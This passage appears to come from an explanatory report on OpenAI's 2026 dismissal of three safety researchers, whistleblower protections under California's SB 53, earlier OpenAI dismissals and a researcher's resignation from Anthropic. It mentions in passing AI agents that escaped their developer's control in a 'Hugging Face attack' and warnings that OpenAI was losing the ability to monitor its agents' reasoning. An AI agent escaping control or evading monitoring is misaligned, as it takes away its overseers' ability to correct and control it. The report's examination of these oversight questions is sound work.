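On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also asked it to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In a separate post, Korbak wrote that he believed the company had dismissed him for warning, over several months, that it was losing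 the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the letter about outside evaluators and monitoring. The company also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

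OpenAI's public explanation differs from what the researchers say it told them. According to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, yet Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard. A spokeswoman later said that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself, and that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. These statements could all be true. OpenAI might, for instance, object to something Wang did with an email rather than to her ability to open it, though it has not said so.

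OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rule each broke. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. The researchers do not appear to have published the document Balesni sent or the authorisation he says he had. With both, an outsider could at least check whether he sent more than OpenAI allowed.

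### Responses since October

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, who denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR's silence is weak evidence of who is right, because METR needs OpenAI's permission to examine the company's systems, so it has good reason to avoid a quarrel.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, but once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, the committees they lead could subpoena the same information.

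Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. His complaint, which no court has yet tested, describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with already public material. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. Although the suit concerns OpenAI's agents, not its dismissals, it could force the company to hand over internal records, including any staff warnings about monitoring.

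The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but that has not happened. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

However, the new agreements restrict conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, another of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from such discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it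 independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

These rules make it harder for an employee to break a policy by accident. They also mean that an employee who wants to tell Apollo something her managers would prefer to hide may have to tell the company first. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, should share information with METR's evaluators unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures. An employee can follow that rule without asking permission for each conversation.

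### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

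In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for sharing with board members a memo that criticised OpenAI's security. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

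Office politics is another possible explanation for Aschenbrenner's dismissal, besides the leak and the memo. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman in November 2023, and Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

The case resembles Balesni's. Both men say they shared a document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and both had taken a concern to the board. This may mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics, or that safety researchers, who often value outside advice, are more likely than other staff to break those rules.

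In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had objected to its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. She had warned that it would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*, a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

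A company has to address a well-founded discrimination complaint even if the person accused has criticised one of its products. But it might take a weak complaint more seriously if it wants that person to leave. The public has seen neither the complaint nor the evidence, so it can't tell which happened.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026, days after reading METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The report had shocked him, and he left with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers thought their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

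As reported, he described what insiders believe and revealed no particular event that Anthropic had hidden. His resignation was therefore closer to a protest than to a whistleblower's report. The evidence that alarmed him was already public and concerned a competitor, so he could explain himself without disclosing Anthropic's secrets.

The resignation cost him money, because he left before his equity vested, as NDTV reported in September.

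More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already expressed fears similar to Coxon's in July, when they signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. After Coxon left, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development, and on 12 September Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause in the development of advanced AI that month, Common Dreams reported. It is uncertain how much of this was due to Coxon, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many of the same people.

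Coxon's case is easier to interpret than the dismissals at OpenAI because he chose when to leave and gave his own reasons. But resignation is a poor substitute for whistleblower protection, because it works best for someone who can afford to lose unvested shares and whose message doesn't depend on confidential evidence. If Korbak had resigned in August over METR's limited access, the investigation would have lost the employee who was arguing for more access.

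### Is talking to an evaluator a protected disclosure?

California law probably does not protect staff who disclose information to an outside safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that does, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not conclude that the dismissals were justified, because he did not know what the three dismissed staff had shared or with whom.

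Korbak could argue that telling METR about a problem was much like telling OpenAI, which had brought METR in to investigate. But California protects reports to managers and to certain colleagues, and METR's staff were neither. His better argument is that he had permission, since OpenAI had told him to work with METR, but permission is not legal protection. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless the law forbids that reason. Dismissing an employee for doing an assigned job badly, or even for doing it well, does not necessarily break a whistleblower law.

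The researchers' internal complaints may matter more than their conversations with METR. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak because he had told his managers that the company was losing the ability to monitor agents, he might have a claim under SB 53. He would have to be a covered employee, which seems likely because he was investigating agents that had escaped their developer's control. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a debate about how to design future models is too general to meet that test. The Hugging Face attack would help his case by showing that agents had already escaped, but the harm he feared would still have to meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk.

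Wang would have more difficulty claiming legal protection, because a programme manager on a safety team may not have been responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. The law also protects reports to particular recipients, and her best-known public act was signing the open letter on slower development, which was addressed to everyone.

If any of the dismissed employees could show that a protected complaint had probably contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI, which would have to show the court the evidence it has kept from the public. OpenAI would probably win if it proved that the employee had leaked model designs, but probably not if it proved only that the employee had used disappearing messages, especially if colleagues who used them kept their jobs.

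The three would have been legally safer reporting to Attorney General Bonta. SB 53 lists his office among the recipients of protected reports, and he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. A covered employee who told him that OpenAI was losing control of its agents would have had a much stronger claim than one who told Greenblatt. However, his office's lawyers may not know how to read an agent's reasoning, which is what METR hired Greenblatt to do.

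### Why outsiders can't establish the motive

The people most worried about safety are often the ones who talk most to outside safety groups, so a company could dismiss the same three people whether it was punishing critics or strictly enforcing its confidentiality rules. The timing does little to show which motive applied, because the dismissals came shortly after both METR's embarrassing report and a damaging leak.

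OpenAI's silence also fits both explanations. Companies usually keep employment matters private, and OpenAI may have legal reasons to do so. But it might also be describing the misconduct vaguely because the details would look trivial. Its support for the letter's recommendations is also weak evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary sympathetic to the researchers, thezvi observes that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

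Even OpenAI's executives may not know exactly why they acted. One of them may have sincerely believed that Korbak broke the rules, but believed it more readily because he was a nuisance. A court can deal with mixed motives by asking whether the company would have dismissed him anyway, but newspaper readers can't settle that question.

The best evidence would be a comparison with the other employees OpenAI questioned, but only OpenAI has the information needed to make it. If ten people had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and OpenAI had dismissed only the three who had criticised it, that would strongly suggest retaliation. If it had dismissed everyone who had shared model designs, including people who had never raised a safety concern, the company's account would be much more convincing.

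### What better records would have settled

OpenAI could have given each researcher a letter stating the rule, the act that broke it, and the date. The researchers could then have answered a specific accusation, and the company could not have changed its explanation later. To avoid revealing the secret, the letter could have described the information in general terms, such as "a diagram of model architecture".

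OpenAI may have concluded from 2024 that it is safer not to explain dismissals. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse. A company that expects a dismissed employee to repeat its reasons in public has an incentive not to give any. Companies may therefore stop explaining dismissals voluntarily, which is an argument for requiring explanations by law or contract.

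Written rules set before the investigation would have been even more useful. When OpenAI appointed Korbak, it could have listed the topics he was allowed to discuss with METR and the software he should use. He would then have known whether using Signal broke a rule, and the company could not have treated it as misconduct if the list allowed it.

OpenAI's own security team ran the leak inquiry, and Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. An independent investigator appointed by the board's Safety and Security Committee could have examined the facts that neither side has published. The investigator could have read the authorisation, inspected the document, and compared the three with the others under suspicion, then published a short conclusion, such as that two of the three had shared restricted designs and one had not. An internal audit team that reported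 to the board could also have done this, if it had taken no part in the inquiry.

Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a "basic security best practice", and it does keep secrets safe if someone steals a phone. But it also destroyed messages that might have cleared him, and an investigator could not have recovered them. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by providing a secure channel that kept a copy for an independent custodian.

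Uncertainty about why three employees lost their jobs may also silence people OpenAI never meant to deter. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees who don't know which act led to the job losses can feel safe only by avoiding everything the three did, including talking to METR.

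### How often retaliation happens

OpenAI's dismissals in 2024 and 2026 involved six people, counting Izmailov. Nobody has published how many employees raised serious safety concerns in that time and kept their jobs, so the rate of dismissal among them is unknown. Six dismissals would be alarming if only 20 employees had raised concerns, but if 1,000 had, six might be fewer than the company would have dismissed for ordinary reasons.

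Wang counted 1,386 signatories to the open letter on slower development, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. If these companies dismiss 2% of their staff each year for reasons unrelated to safety, about seven signatories would lose their jobs within three months of signing, even if nobody retaliated. A journalist could report all seven dismissals accurately and still mislead readers into thinking the companies had retaliated.

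Publicised cases can also make retaliation look rarer than it is. Reporters are more likely to hear about a well-known researcher than about a contractor whose manager didn't renew the contract. An employee may accept a settlement and stay quiet, or may never learn that a safety complaint was the reason they weren't promoted. Publicised cases also leave out people who kept silent because they expected retaliation.

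A company's auditors could estimate the rate of retaliation by using personnel records and the log of its reporting channel to compare employees who raised concerns with similar colleagues who did not. They would count how many in each group left, lost pay or missed a promotion over the next year. A single developer might have too few cases to reveal anything but a large difference. If 50 employees raised concerns and the usual dismissal rate was 2%, the auditors would expect one dismissal. Two or three would prove little, but ten would need an explanation.
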